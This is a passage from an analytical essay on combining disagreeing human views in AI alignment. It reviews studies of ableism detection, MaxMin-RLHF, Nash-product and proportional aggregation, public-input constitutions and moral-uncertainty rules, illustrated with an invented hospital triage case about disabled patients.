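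### Testing models against disabled people's judgements

*Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models recognise ableist speech about autistic people. Two graduate students who identify as autistic labelled randomly selected sentences and discussed their disagreements. The researchers used the 283 sentences on which the two fully agreed as the standard for assessing four small models, Gemma-2 9B, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B.

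The models relied heavily on particular words, often marking "aspie" as ableist even when an autistic person used it to describe themselves. They also accepted sentences that called autism a deficit or an illness, though human raters had marked those sentences as ableist. A content filter that worked this way would remove some of autistic people's own conversations and leave up much of what they object to.

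Telling a model whose view to take did not substantially improve its agreement with human raters when Rizvi and her co-authors tried it in two ways. They assigned personas, for instance by telling a model that it was an annotator who had scored very high on a questionnaire about autistic traits, and they separately supplied examples labelled by people with such scores. Some models began to mark more or fewer sentences as ableist without becoming more accurate. The models were better at reproducing the labels of raters who were biased against autistic people.

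Developers have since released far more capable models, and two students are a narrow basis for judging what autistic people think. So the test is weak evidence about today's systems, but it is a reason not to assume that a persona will supply a judgement missing from the training data. (Using models as simulated members of a group raises further problems.)

Mahika Phutane, Ananya Seelam and Aditya Vashistha (2025) made a similar comparison in *"Cold, Calculated, and Condescending"*, using social-media comments, one of which called it inspiring that the other person could make their own coffee. Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) found in *DisaBench* that models systematically underestimated harm compared with disabled raters. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) add in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* that the models' explanations differed from disabled participants'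 in moral framing and detail, and came across as condescending.

DisaBench is a set of test prompts that Kim and her co-authors, all at Microsoft, built with disabled people. More than 100 people took part in workshops to identify how AI systems harm them. Disabled contributors could also veto any proposed category of harm they did not find meaningful. This gave them an effective say in what the test measured, but they could not add a category just by insisting on it, because it also had to be observable in models' answers.

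The researchers put 175 prompts to Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4. Four raters with experience of disability judged the 525 answers, with two raters judging each one. When both raters agreed on an answer, they judged it harmful 17.5% of the time. Many of the harmful answers contained no abuse and responded to ordinary questions. For example, a blind person who asks how to fry an egg may be told to touch the hot pan.

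Two automatic filters caught only 1% and 2% of the answers that the raters considered harmful. Neither filter was designed to detect dangerous cooking advice, so this isn't a fair test of their intended job, but a developer who relied on them would miss nearly all of these answers.

The two raters disagreed about 143 answers, more than a quarter of the total. Although the test was built to reflect disabled people's judgement, a fifth person with no lived experience of disability decided these cases, judging 86 of them safe. This person had experience of testing AI systems for failures but, Kim and colleagues report, flagged fewer subtle harms than raters whose own experience matched the harm.

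### Why disabled readers preferred the AI's explanations

The study by Smith, Chilton and Bragg had a more favourable result for AI. They had GPT-4o write short stories about disabled characters and kept those in which disabled readers found subtle ableism. They then asked 110 disabled people and, separately, GPT-4o to identify the ableist phrases, explain the problem and suggest better wording. Just over 100 other disabled people compared the two sets of comments, believing that an AI had written both.

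These readers agreed with the human and AI comments about equally, with average agreement of 72.3%. Overall, 43.9% preferred the AI's comments, 23.4% preferred the human ones, and the rest had no preference. They found the AI's comments clearer and more consistent. They valued the human comments for their emotional depth and knowledge of disability culture, but some found them wordy. The AI's corrections sometimes went too far, and one Deaf participant complained that removing a mention of deafness had made the character's portrayal less nuanced.

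This is good evidence that a model can explain ableism in a way that disabled readers accept. But it does not contradict the finding that models underestimate harm. Readers rated only the sentences that the human or AI comments had flagged, so missing an ableist sentence would not have lowered GPT-4o's score. GPT-4o was also instructed to find every ableist phrase, whereas a model in ordinary use has to notice ableism without being asked to look for it.

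The comparison with humans has a weakness too. The researchers merged many people's comments into one version, drafting parts of it with GPT-4o and then editing the drafts against the originals. Some of the wordiness and inconsistency that readers disliked may therefore have come from the merging rather than from the commenters. All the participants had university degrees and some training in diversity or disability, so other disabled people might have judged differently.

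### Predicting how the targeted group would rate a comment

Losing a group's judgement matters most when a comment is about that group. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue in *When the Majority is Wrong* that the people a statement may demean are usually well suited to judging whether it is harmful, because they would bear the harm and are likely to have relevant experience. The researchers built a system to estimate how those people would judge a statement.

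The system learns from a set of online comments, each rated by five people from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive). The raters also gave details such as their race, gender and politics, and answered questions about their experiences online. The first part of the system learns to predict a person's rating from the comment and a description of that person. It trains on every rating separately, so a lone objection remains in the data.

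The second part reads only the comment and identifies the group or groups it may harm. The system then finds the comment's raters who belong to those groups and predicts what rating each would give and how much they would disagree with one another. If a comment insults women, for example, the system predicts how the women among its raters would judge it, even if most of the raters were men.

On average, the system's estimate of the targeted group's mean rating was off by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the raters. That error is 22% smaller, but still sizeable on such a short scale. The system also has to identify the targeted group first. In a check of 100 comments, it identified exactly the right groups in 58% of cases and at least some of them in 81%.

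The method would have done little for disabled people with this dataset, because the personal details Fleisig and colleagues list for raters do not include disability. The system might correctly identify a comment as targeting disabled people but find no matching raters.

Fleisig and her co-authors warn that predicting a minority's opinions should not replace including the minority when collecting data. They suggest using the predictions to find comments that need more ratings from a particular community, or that a person should review. The group's estimated view then counts as evidence, but someone else makes the decision.

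### Jury learning and later methods

A year earlier, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues (2022) had introduced *jury learning*. As Fleisig and her co-authors describe it, the system predicts how individual raters would judge a comment. The user chooses the characteristics of a jury, and the system reports the spread of the jurors' predicted judgements and an overall verdict. For instance, a moderator could require that half the jurors be disabled. An ordinary majority vote also weights groups, but the weights depend on who happened to sign up as a rater.

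The user still has to recognise which group a comment concerns. Fleisig and her co-authors point out that users may misidentify the group, or choose jurors who are likely to agree with them. Their own system identifies the group automatically instead, but it also makes mistakes.

The two methods also differ in the information they need about raters. When both could track individuals across many comments, jury learning had an average error of 0.61, compared with 0.80 for the newer system. Without that tracking, the newer system had a slightly lower error, 0.77 compared with 0.81 for jury learning. Tracking individuals can therefore make predictions much more accurate, but it requires a record of what each person said, which is a privacy risk if the record includes their disability.

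Earlier work on disagreement among raters mostly concerned classifying text. Ali, Zhao and their co-authors extended it to the training of chatbots. Oesterling, Ren and their co-authors propose adding an under-represented group's distinctive rules to those learned from the majority. If any group's rule marks a reply as unsafe, the combined model does too, no matter how many other people consider it safe.

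That is closer to a veto than to extra weight. The rules can add a group's objections but cannot remove anyone else's, so they would help a group whose complaints the majority ignores but not an autistic person whose use of "aspie" the system already flags. They could make that person's problem worse if other groups objected to the word.

### How much extra weight would change the treatment decision?

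In the invented hospital case, Rule A (expected QALYs) beat Rule B (chance of survival) when everyone's ratings counted equally. Now suppose that each disabled person's ratings count *w* times as much as a non-disabled person's. The totals are:

- Rule A: (90 × 0.6) + (10 × 0.1 × *w*) = 54 + *w*
- Rule B: (90 × 0.5) + (10 × 0.6 × *w*) = 45 + 6*w*

Rule B wins when 45 + 6*w* is greater than 54 + *w*, that is, when *w* is above 1.8. Each average is the total divided by the combined weight of all 100 people, 90 + 10*w*. The last column of the table gives the number of disabled people who would have the same influence on a jury of twelve.

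| Weight per disabled person | Rule A | Rule B | Disabled jurors out of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 1.2 |
| 1.8 | 0.517 | 0.517 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 6 |

With a weight of 9, the ten disabled people together have as much influence as the ninety non-disabled people. If people had each voted for one rule instead of rating both, that weight would have produced a tie at 90 to 90.

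Choosing a weight just above 1.8 because it makes Rule B win would be circular, so the extra weight needs a justification that doesn't depend on the result. The threshold also depends on how strongly non-disabled people prefer Rule A. If they preferred it by 0.2 instead of 0.1, the threshold would double to 3.6, even if disabled people's judgements stayed the same.

The least controversial reason for extra weight is to correct a biased sample. About 16% of the world's population has a significant disability, according to a World Health Organization estimate that Kim and her co-authors cite. If the 100 people were a sample of raters and should have matched that share, each of the ten disabled raters would need a weight of about 1.71. Rule A would still win, but by only 0.004. This correction gives disabled people only the influence they would have had if the developers had recruited fairly.

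Better knowledge could justify a higher weight. The emergency-care workers badly underestimated the quality of life with a spinal injury, which is a reason to trust disabled people more on that subject. But the survey does not imply that a disabled person's judgement is worth 1.8 times anyone else's, and disabled people may know no more than others about a patient's chance of survival. If other people's ratings depend on a mistaken belief about disability, it would be better to correct the belief and ask them again.

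Higher stakes are a less convincing reason to give disabled people's ratings extra weight here, because the ratings already show how much people care. Each disabled person has five times as much at stake as each non-disabled person, so multiplying their ratings by 5 would count the same stakes twice. Angell and Huseby's proposal to match votes to stakes would give a weight of 5, but they made it for votes, which do not show how much people care.

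A weight of 9 has to be justified differently, by arguing that the two *groups* should count equally however many people belong to each. The United States Senate treats states this way. This is a possible political settlement, but it gives each non-disabled patient one-ninth of a disabled patient's influence, even though some non-disabled patients may also die without treatment. The weight also depends entirely on the sizes of the groups. If only one person in the hundred were disabled, that person would have to count 99 times. Maximin avoids choosing a weight because it considers only how the worst-off group does, but it has its own difficulties.

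A modest extra weight is easy to defend when the sample is biased, though in this case it is slightly too small to change the decision. Justifying a much larger weight requires a claim about knowledge or equality that ratings cannot provide.

### Who decides who is affected?

Extra weight makes it valuable to belong to the group, so someone has to decide who does. It isn't obvious whether a person with depression, mild hearing loss or failing kidneys should count as disabled under a treatment rule. Rule B also has its own affected group, since it puts patients with a poor chance of survival at the back of the queue, and some of those patients will be disabled too.

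In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) examines how people could exploit decisions like these. He defines manipulation broadly, as any action that changes society's combined values in a way that gives the person acting a result they prefer. For example, someone could give standing only to allies, ask loaded questions, or draw the boundaries between groups to favour one side, as politicians do when they gerrymander electoral districts.

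This could easily happen in the hospital case. Suppose the disabled and non-disabled groups have equal weight, so Rule B wins. An official then widens the definition of disability to include 30 people with mild conditions, who rated the rules as the other non-disabled people did. The enlarged group's average rating is 0.475 for Rule A and 0.525 for Rule B. When this group and the remaining 60 people are given equal weight, Rule A wins by about 0.54 to 0.51, even though nobody has changed their mind. The official can also describe the wider definition as inclusive.

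Narrowing the definition can have the same effect if the weight is fixed. With a weight of 2 for each of the ten disabled people, Rule B wins by 57 points to 56. If a stricter test removes the extra weight from five of them, Rule A wins by 55.5 to 54.

Baum thinks some manipulation is acceptable, since his definition of it includes even moral education. Widening the definition of who has standing might correct an unjust exclusion, for example if people with mental illness had been left out. But society's combined values cannot settle which changes are legitimate, just as they cannot settle who has standing, so Baum concludes that designers need a separate ethical standard for judging these changes.

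A group's size may be the result of past injustice. Baum gives the example of genocide against Indigenous peoples, which left fewer people to hold and express their values. A system that gave equal weight to everyone now alive would perpetuate that loss. In the extreme case, it could give someone a reason to kill people who disagree with them. This is an argument for giving some groups more weight than their share of the population, but it doesn't determine how much more.

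There is no neutral way to check who belongs to a group. Some people may lie to gain influence if they can declare their own membership. Requiring a medical certificate would let physicians decide whose views receive extra weight, although the weight was partly meant to balance the judgement of professionals like them. Keeping a list of members can also be dangerous. Fleisig and her co-authors note that it may be unsafe for members of a seriously persecuted group to identify themselves as raters.

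Developers could at least publish the definition and the weight before they collect any ratings, and let people who have been left out challenge them. That would make it harder to change the definition after seeing which rule the ratings favoured. Developers could still choose a convenient definition at the start, particularly if they could guess how each group would answer.

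## Which ways of combining views protect a minority from being outvoted?

Extra weight protects a small group only if someone sets it high enough. Other methods of combining the ratings don't require anyone to choose a weight. In the invented hospital case, several of these methods select Rule B (chance of survival) over Rule A (expected QALYs) while counting each disabled person only once.

### Maximin training

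*Maximin* picks the option whose worst-off group does best. Rule A's lowest rating is 0.1, from the disabled group, and Rule B's is 0.5, from the non-disabled group, so maximin picks Rule B. The size of each group doesn't affect the result.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) built this rule into the training of language models in *MaxMin-RLHF*. Ordinary RLHF fits one reward model to everybody's choices, and that model learns an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much data each group supplied. They prove that, compared with a model trained for one group alone, the shared model falls short for that group by at least a constant times ε(1 − η), where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and η is its share of the data. For equally distinctive groups, this minimum shortfall is 1.8 times as large for a group that supplies 10% of the data as for one that supplies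 half.

Their method sorts raters by what they choose, not by who they are. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats until the assignments settle. It then trains the language model to maximise:

(average reward of the worst-off group) − β × (distance from the original model)

The second term limits how far the language model can drift from its earlier behaviour, and β sets the strength of this limit. At each step, the algorithm finds the group currently doing worst and adjusts the model towards that group's preferences.

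In a small test on film reviews, 80% of the preference data favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews without regard to length, while maximin training produced reviews that were both positive and short. A larger test used GPT-4 as the raters. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, the single reward model predicted the minority's choices correctly only 42% of the time, worse than chance. A language model trained on that data beat its untrained original in 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. With maximin training, the figures were 57.5% and 60%.

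These tests were fairly easy for maximin because a film review can be both short and positive, while the hospital has to follow one rule. Maximin also needs enough data from the worst-off group to learn what that group wants. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review test with smaller minorities and found that a minority needed about 20% of the data before it did roughly as well as the majority. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's ratings, so its errors grow as the group shrinks. A developer could therefore give the worst-off group absolute priority and still fail it by misjudging what it wants. The ten disabled people in the hospital case would be well below 20%.

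Mukherjee and colleagues propose treating each group's preferences as a different mixture of the same few traits. Everyone's data helps identify the traits, so the minority's own data is needed only to estimate its mixture. In their experiments, this raised the win rate by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF. The method should help most when a minority cares about the same things as other groups but weighs them differently. If the minority objects to something nobody else notices, the majority's data will contain little evidence of it. *MPO* (2025) also finds practical limitations in maximin training, and proposes mixing different groups' preferences in a later processing step instead.

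Maximin has a more basic problem that better data would not fix: it ignores everyone except the worst-off. Suppose the hospital had to choose between Rule A, which ninety people rate 0.6 and ten rate 0.1, and a new rule that everyone rates 0.11. Under maximin, the hospital would choose the new rule, even though ninety people's ratings would fall by 0.49 and the other ten's would rise by only 0.01.

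### The Nash product

The *Nash product*, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies ratings instead of adding them. To allow for the size of each group, one raises its rating to the power of its share of the population:

- Rule A: 0.6^0.9 × 0.1^0.1 = 0.502
- Rule B: 0.5^0.9 × 0.6^0.1 = 0.509

Rule B wins narrowly, because multiplying the ratings makes proportional changes matter. Moving from Rule B to Rule A multiplies each non-disabled person's rating by 1.2 and divides each disabled person's by 6. There are nine non-disabled people for every disabled person, and their nine gains together multiply the product by about 5.2, which is not enough to offset the division by 6.

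*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) gives a formula in which one number, the degree of aversion to inequality, determines how ratings are combined. At 0 the formula adds the ratings, at 1 it multiplies them, and as the number grows without limit it approaches maximin, which counts only the worst-off. In the hospital case, the formula chooses Rule A below about 0.9 and Rule B above it, so the product, at 1, only just protects the disabled group.

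Moore and colleagues also tested which compromises people prefer. Participants imagined that a local health department was considering three proposals, each with different benefits for three groups of equal size. In one scenario, the proposals would reduce the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
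| Proposal 2 | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal 3 | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours Proposal 2 and the product favours Proposal 3. Across scenarios where the two rules gave different results, 116 of 216 answers matched the product and 37 matched the sum. When participants also saw charts of the proposals, between 145 and 165 answers matched the product. Participants also preferred the product to maximin when the two differed.

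All the participants were American. Many seem to have struggled with the numbers when they had no charts, since only 56 of 132 answers were right even when both rules favoured the same proposal. The groups were also the same size, so the experiment did not test whether people would protect a small minority from a large majority. Popularity would be an odd argument for such a rule anyway, because the rule is meant to protect people from popular opinion.

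The product also depends on where the scale starts. Adding 0.1 to everyone's ratings would make Rule A win by 0.618 to 0.609 without changing anyone's preferences. In bargaining theory, zero usually stands for what people get if they fail to agree, but it is not obvious what a hospital's patients would get in that case. A single rating of 0 makes the whole product 0, so anyone willing to rate an option 0 could veto it.

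### Proportional representation of opinion

Maximin and the Nash product each produce a single winner, while proportional representation keeps several views, as in a parliament where smaller parties also get seats.

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, apply the idea to opinions that people write in their own words. Their process produces a slate, a short list of statements that represents the participants in proportion to their numbers. Voting theory usually starts with a fixed list of candidates, but here any statement could be a candidate, so a language model writes new statements and predicts how people would respond to them. They first prove that the slate is representative if the model does both tasks perfectly, and then test how closely a real model comes. They used the process to summarise opinions from a survey about abortion policy. A follow-up with the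 same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), proves guarantees for a model that does the tasks only approximately, and limits the total length of the slate.

Proportionality guarantees a group representation only in proportion to its size. On a common definition, a slate of ten statements for 100 people must include one for any ten people who share a view, so the ten disabled people would be guaranteed a statement if they all agreed. With a slate of five, only groups of twenty or more would have that guarantee.

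Including a statement on a slate also doesn't decide anything. An AI system that explains a controversy could present all the positions, and a proportional slate would stop it from leaving out the unpopular ones. But the hospital could read the disabled patients' objection to Rule A and still follow Rule A. In a decision like that, proportional representation of opinion gives a minority only the right to be heard.

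Developers could also offer several models and let people choose between them. Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, asked whether existing models offer a real choice. They gave 1,649 American adults and leading AI models the same ten dilemmas, which set safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity against one another. In one dilemma, a user who has had a bad day asks for a resignation letter, and the AI can either write it or first go through the user's savings and job prospects. About 19% of participants ranked autonomy highest and 18% helpfulness, but none of the 23 models in the main comparison put either value first. Seven models put equity first, compared with only 7.6% of participants.

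The trilemma in the title is that a small range of models generally cannot both fit individuals as well as possible and serve every group equally well. Mitic and colleagues, who work for a health technology company, calculate that two models, one based entirely on honesty and the other on autonomy, would fit people better on average than all 23. That result depends on their simple linear measure of fit, and few people would want medical advice from a system that gave no weight to safety.

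Choosing an AI model also gives standing to the wrong person in many medical cases. If a doctor picks the model that best matches her own values, that doesn't give her patient any standing.

### Floors and rights that no majority can override

A *floor* excludes any option that leaves someone below a fixed minimum and lets the majority choose from the rest. A floor of 0.2 excludes Rule A, which disabled people rate 0.1, and Rule B wins. A floor restricts the majority less than maximin does, because a group gets no further priority once it is above the minimum.

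*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of aligning AI with human aspirations rather than human flaws, defends a minimum set of principles that people's combined preferences cannot override. It distinguishes the legitimacy of a procedure from the quality of the norms it produces, and points out that majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms. It also doubts that training on combined preferences is very democratic in practice, because the preferences come from whichever raters the developer could afford. Outsiders can at least read and dispute written principles.

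In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026) finds a model for protecting minorities in Ronald Dworkin's theory of how judges should decide cases. Dworkin held that a judge should choose the interpretation that fits past decisions and shows the community's law in its best moral light. In doing this, a judge may find that *fairness*, which Caputo describes as respect for the majority's political morality, conflicts with *justice*, a more abstract principle that the majority may get wrong. On this account, political decisions should mainly follow majority opinion, but this requirement weakens or disappears when serious constitutional rights are at stake.

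Caputo thinks AI constitutions need a similar hierarchy. Their principles currently all rank equally, so a model has no rule for resolving conflicts between them. He would add "meta-principles" for settling these conflicts, including protections for minority rights, and rely on the model to recognise from context when they apply. An AI system advising the hospital might normally defer to the public's preferences about waiting times or clinic locations, but treat a formula that gives less value to disabled people's lives as a question of rights.

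Caputo admits that nobody yet knows how to put meta-principles into a model reliably. Developers could list them separately and mark them as special, but only experiments could show whether a model would then consider them first. The model would also have to decide which cases involve rights, which is hard. In *Buck v. Bell*, eight of the nine Supreme Court justices saw no violation, even though the written Constitution promised equal protection. A model trained mostly on the majority's writing could miss a violation in the same way, and Caputo describes such models as majoritarian machines.

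### When the minority's complaint is unjust

Now suppose that five non-disabled people join the hundred in the hospital case. They believe that scarce treatment should not go to disabled patients, so they rate Rule A at 0.6 and Rule B at 0.05. If they count as a group of their own, the results are:

| Method | Original 100 people | With the five hostile people |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | A (0.55 to 0.51) | A (0.55 to 0.49) |
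| Maximin | B (0.5 to 0.1) | A (0.1 to 0.05) |
| Nash product | B (0.509 to 0.502) | A (0.506 to 0.456) |
| Floor of 0.2 | B | Neither rule passes |

Maximin now protects the hostile group, because they give the lowest rating that either rule receives. The Nash product also switches, and would even if only one hostile person joined. The floor excludes both rules, leaving the hospital without a policy.

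These methods count a low rating regardless of the reason for it. A disabled patient rates Rule A at 0.1 because she may die under it, while a hostile person rates Rule B at 0.05 because it may save the patient's life. People can also exaggerate, as Goodin warned they might about their stakes, by rating Rule B near zero when they only mildly prefer Rule A.

One response is to define the groups by identity. If the five hostile people count as part of the non-disabled group, that group's average rating for Rule B falls only to 0.476, and maximin picks Rule B again. But MaxMin-RLHF sorts people by their choices, so it could easily give people with such unusual preferences their own reward model. Defining groups by identity also brings back the dispute over who belongs to them, and would not work against a hostile group that has its own identity, such as a religious sect or a political party.

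A more promising response is to examine the complaints. Angell and Huseby's moral filter would exclude any interest in harming others from the count. Scanlon's test would compare what each person stands to lose, and being near someone who receives treatment is hardly a loss. The hostile group's complaint would then fail, like the objection to smallpox vaccination, however strongly its members felt.

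A floor is therefore safer if it is based on what happens to people rather than on how they rate it. Suppose the floor is that no patient may lose treatment because a formula scores life with a disability lower. Rule A then fails, however many people like it, and the hostile group gets no matching protection, because nobody has a right that other people go untreated. The drawback is that somebody has to write the floor, and the obvious candidates are the experts and officials whose judgement was in doubt to begin with. Low ratings are still useful as a sign that a group may have a complaint that those writers overlooked.

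### What public-input exercises did with dissent

AI developers have run several exercises to collect the public's views, and each needed a way to handle disagreement. The best documented is the one that Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, ran in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how 1,002 Americans helped write a constitution for a chatbot. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that training could not meet, leaving 275 statements.

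The software, Polis, sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other that agreed. This is a Nash product in which both groups count equally, whatever their size. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had as many ideas as Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cutoff at about 0.723.

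Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates gave the smaller group the power to block statements. If 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller group agreed with a statement, about 86% of all participants would support it, but its score would be only 0.665, so it would fail. Caputo calls the exercise majoritarian and says that it left minority views aside. The rule was not quite majoritarian, since a bare majority could not get anything adopted. But he has a point about the result, because the smaller group could not get a principle adopted without the larger group's support.

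The rule dealt with conflict mostly by excluding statements on which the groups disagreed. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post on the same exercise, lists two of these, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers had supplied a statement that the AI should "prioritize the needs of marginalized communities", but it does not appear in the final constitution. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address how to trade off conflicting principles and left that to the model. Excluding a principle does not make the model neutral on the subject, since it will still answer questions about it one way or another.

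Disabled people nevertheless gained from the public's constitution, which told the model to prefer the answer that was "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". The professionals had missed this, and Anthropic's own constitution had no specific principle about accessibility. The researchers trained one model on each constitution, and the model trained on the public's scored lower for bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with an especially large improvement on disability. But accessibility is an easier case than deciding who should get a ventilator, which nobody asked the participants about, because an accessible answer takes almost nothing away from other users.

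It is also impossible to tell what disabled participants thought. The researchers chose a sample that matched the adult population on age, gender, income and region, but not on disability, and they screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. They formed the two opinion groups from voting patterns, so disabled people would have formed a bloc only if enough of them happened to vote alike and differently from others.

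In 2023, OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to try out methods of public input. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports the results of OpenAI's own survey of just over 1,000 people from several countries, who ranked possible answers to contentious questions and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes. It adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. This form of standing gave participants evidential weight but no vote. They could reveal mistakes that OpenAI was willing to recognise, but OpenAI made the final decision.

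The *Habermas Machine*, an experimental system from Google DeepMind, asks a group's members to criticize the statement it drafts for them. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system compared the predicted rankings and showed the group the statement that did best. The members wrote criticisms, and the language model used them to revise the statement.

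Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. An analysis of the texts found that the revised statements incorporated dissenters' criticisms while respecting the majority's position. This treats a minority better than a majority vote does, which may matter a good deal to people used to being ignored. But the groups also moved towards the majority's position. The majority may have had better arguments, or a fluent, courteous summary may have made the minority less willing to hold out. Rule A would still put disabled people further down the queue, even if it were kindly worded and they agreed to it.

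Small groups also have the same problem as small panels of raters. Most randomly chosen groups of five would have no disabled member, so the system would have no criticism from a disabled person to incorporate. Organisers could recruit extra disabled members, which amounts to giving them extra weight.

### Schuster and Kilov's objection

Schuster and Kilov argue that RLHF, constitutional AI and crowdsourced moral judgements do not give a person who disagrees with a controversial output enough reason to accept it. That reason could be epistemic, if the way the system reached the output makes it likely to be right, or political, if the output came from a procedure with a legitimate claim on the person, even when the output is wrong.

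The public-input exercises largely support them. A thousand people's votes on a chatbot's principles are weak evidence about who should receive scarce treatment, especially if few of the voters have lived with a disability. The political reason for giving the votes weight is also weak, because most people whom the chatbot affects did not take part, and those who did cannot remove the company's management if it ignores them.

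Steingrüber and Baum reply that a more legitimate body could use the same tools. A defender of the protective rules could add that these rules give dissenters a better reason to accept a result than majority voting does. If Rule A won by 90 votes to 10, the hospital could only tell a disabled patient that more people wanted it. Under a floor, the hospital could tell her that no permitted rule would discount her life because of her disability, whatever the vote. She could accept that reason even if she lost on everything else. But people also disagree about which protective rule is right, and a committee that used maximin to choose between maximin and the Nash product would have assumed the answer.

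Another reply is that elected governments face the same difficulty. Every law has reasonable opponents, and most of them obey it without believing that the majority was right. They had an equal vote, they can campaign to repeal the law, and in many countries they can ask a court to strike it down. If those conditions are enough to make a law legitimate, an AI system would not need everyone's agreement to be legitimate. This seems to me the best answer to Schuster and Kilov in principle, but it does little to show that existing systems are legitimate. None of the three exercises gave participants a binding vote, a regular chance to reopen the result or an independent body to appeal to.

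A system can sometimes avoid outvoting a minority by not taking sides. If it is asked whether a couple should have a prenatal test, it can describe what disabled people, parents and physicians say and leave the decision to the couple. It can't do this when it ranks patients for treatment, because any ranking favours some patients over others.

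## Can an AI system hedge between the consensus and dissenting moral views?

A system that has to rank patients must act on some moral view, but it does not have to treat that view as certain. *Moral uncertainty* is uncertainty about which moral view is right, rather than about facts. Philosophers have proposed several rules for making decisions under moral uncertainty, and most start by giving each view a *credence*, the probability that it is correct.

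Hedging is attractive for a group that experts outvote because a view with a credence of 0.2 can affect the decision even if nobody on the expert panel holds it. The panel only has to admit that it might be wrong.

### How the main rules decide the treatment case

Suppose the hospital adds a compromise, Rule C, to Rule A (expected QALYs) and Rule B (chance of survival). Rule C ranks patients by the years of life that treatment would add, counting every year equally, whoever lives it. The designers take two moral views seriously. On the health-maximising view, which most of their experts hold, the best rule is the one that produces the most health. On the equal-regard view, a rule must not treat disabled patients' lives as worth less than other people's. The invented scores show how good or bad each rule is on each view.

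| | Credence | Rule A | Rule C | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-maximising view | 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Equal-regard view | 0.2 | −60 | −5 | 0 |

Rule C sacrifices little health. It scores slightly below zero on the equal-regard view because it would still rank patients lower if their disabilities shorten life.

The simplest approach is to follow the most likely view, which here means Rule A. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, point out that the result depends on how one divides the views. If someone has 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, split equally among ten versions, each version has only 9% and egoism is their most likely view. Similarly, if the designers split the health-maximising view into five equally likely versions, each would have a credence of 0.16. The equal-regard view would then be the most likely, and the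 hospital would adopt Rule B.

Following the likeliest view also ignores how much is at stake. To *maximise expected choiceworthiness*, one multiplies each view's score by its credence and adds the results:

- Rule A: (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × −60) = −4
- Rule C: (0.8 × 8) + (0.2 × −5) = 5.4
- Rule B: 0

Rule C comes out best because it avoids most of what is wrong with Rule A on the equal-regard view and loses little on the other view. But this sum assumes that a point on one view matters as much as a point on the other, and there is no widely accepted way to decide, for example, how many lost years of healthy life are as bad as one act of discrimination.

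A third rule avoids the comparison by putting the views on a common scale. It subtracts a view's average score from each of its scores, then divides the results by the scores' standard deviation, which measures how spread out they are. Every view's scores are then equally spread out, so no view gains influence just because its numbers are bigger. The average is 6 and the standard deviation about 4.3 for the health-maximising scores, compared with −21.7 and 27.2 for the equal-regard scores.

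| Method | Rule A | Rule C | Rule B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest view | 10 | 8 | 0 | A |
| Expected choiceworthiness | −4 | 5.4 | 0 | C |
| Equal variance | 0.46 | 0.49 | −0.95 | C |

The compromise still ranks first after scaling, but only narrowly. With the original numbers, the gap between Rules A and C is 27.5 times as large on the equal-regard view as on the health-maximising view, but after scaling it is only about 4.4 times as large. If the credence in the health-maximising view rises from 0.80 to just above 0.81, Rule A ranks first.

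### What Ecoffet and Lehman built

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) turned two such rules into training methods and tested them on simulated trolley problems. In the classic version, a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. Under utilitarianism all the harm counts, while under the rival theory, a simple form of deontology (an ethics of duties and prohibitions), only harm that the agent causes counts.

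The first method, Nash voting, gives each theory an equal budget of votes to spend for or against the available actions, then scales the votes by the theory's credence. It is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and differs from the Nash product. When the agent faced a single decision, each theory's best strategy was to spend its whole budget on its favourite action, so the theory with more credence always won, whether the trolley threatened two people or many. When the agent faced two decisions in a row and the stakes of the second were unknown, theories saved some of their budget if little was at stake in the first.

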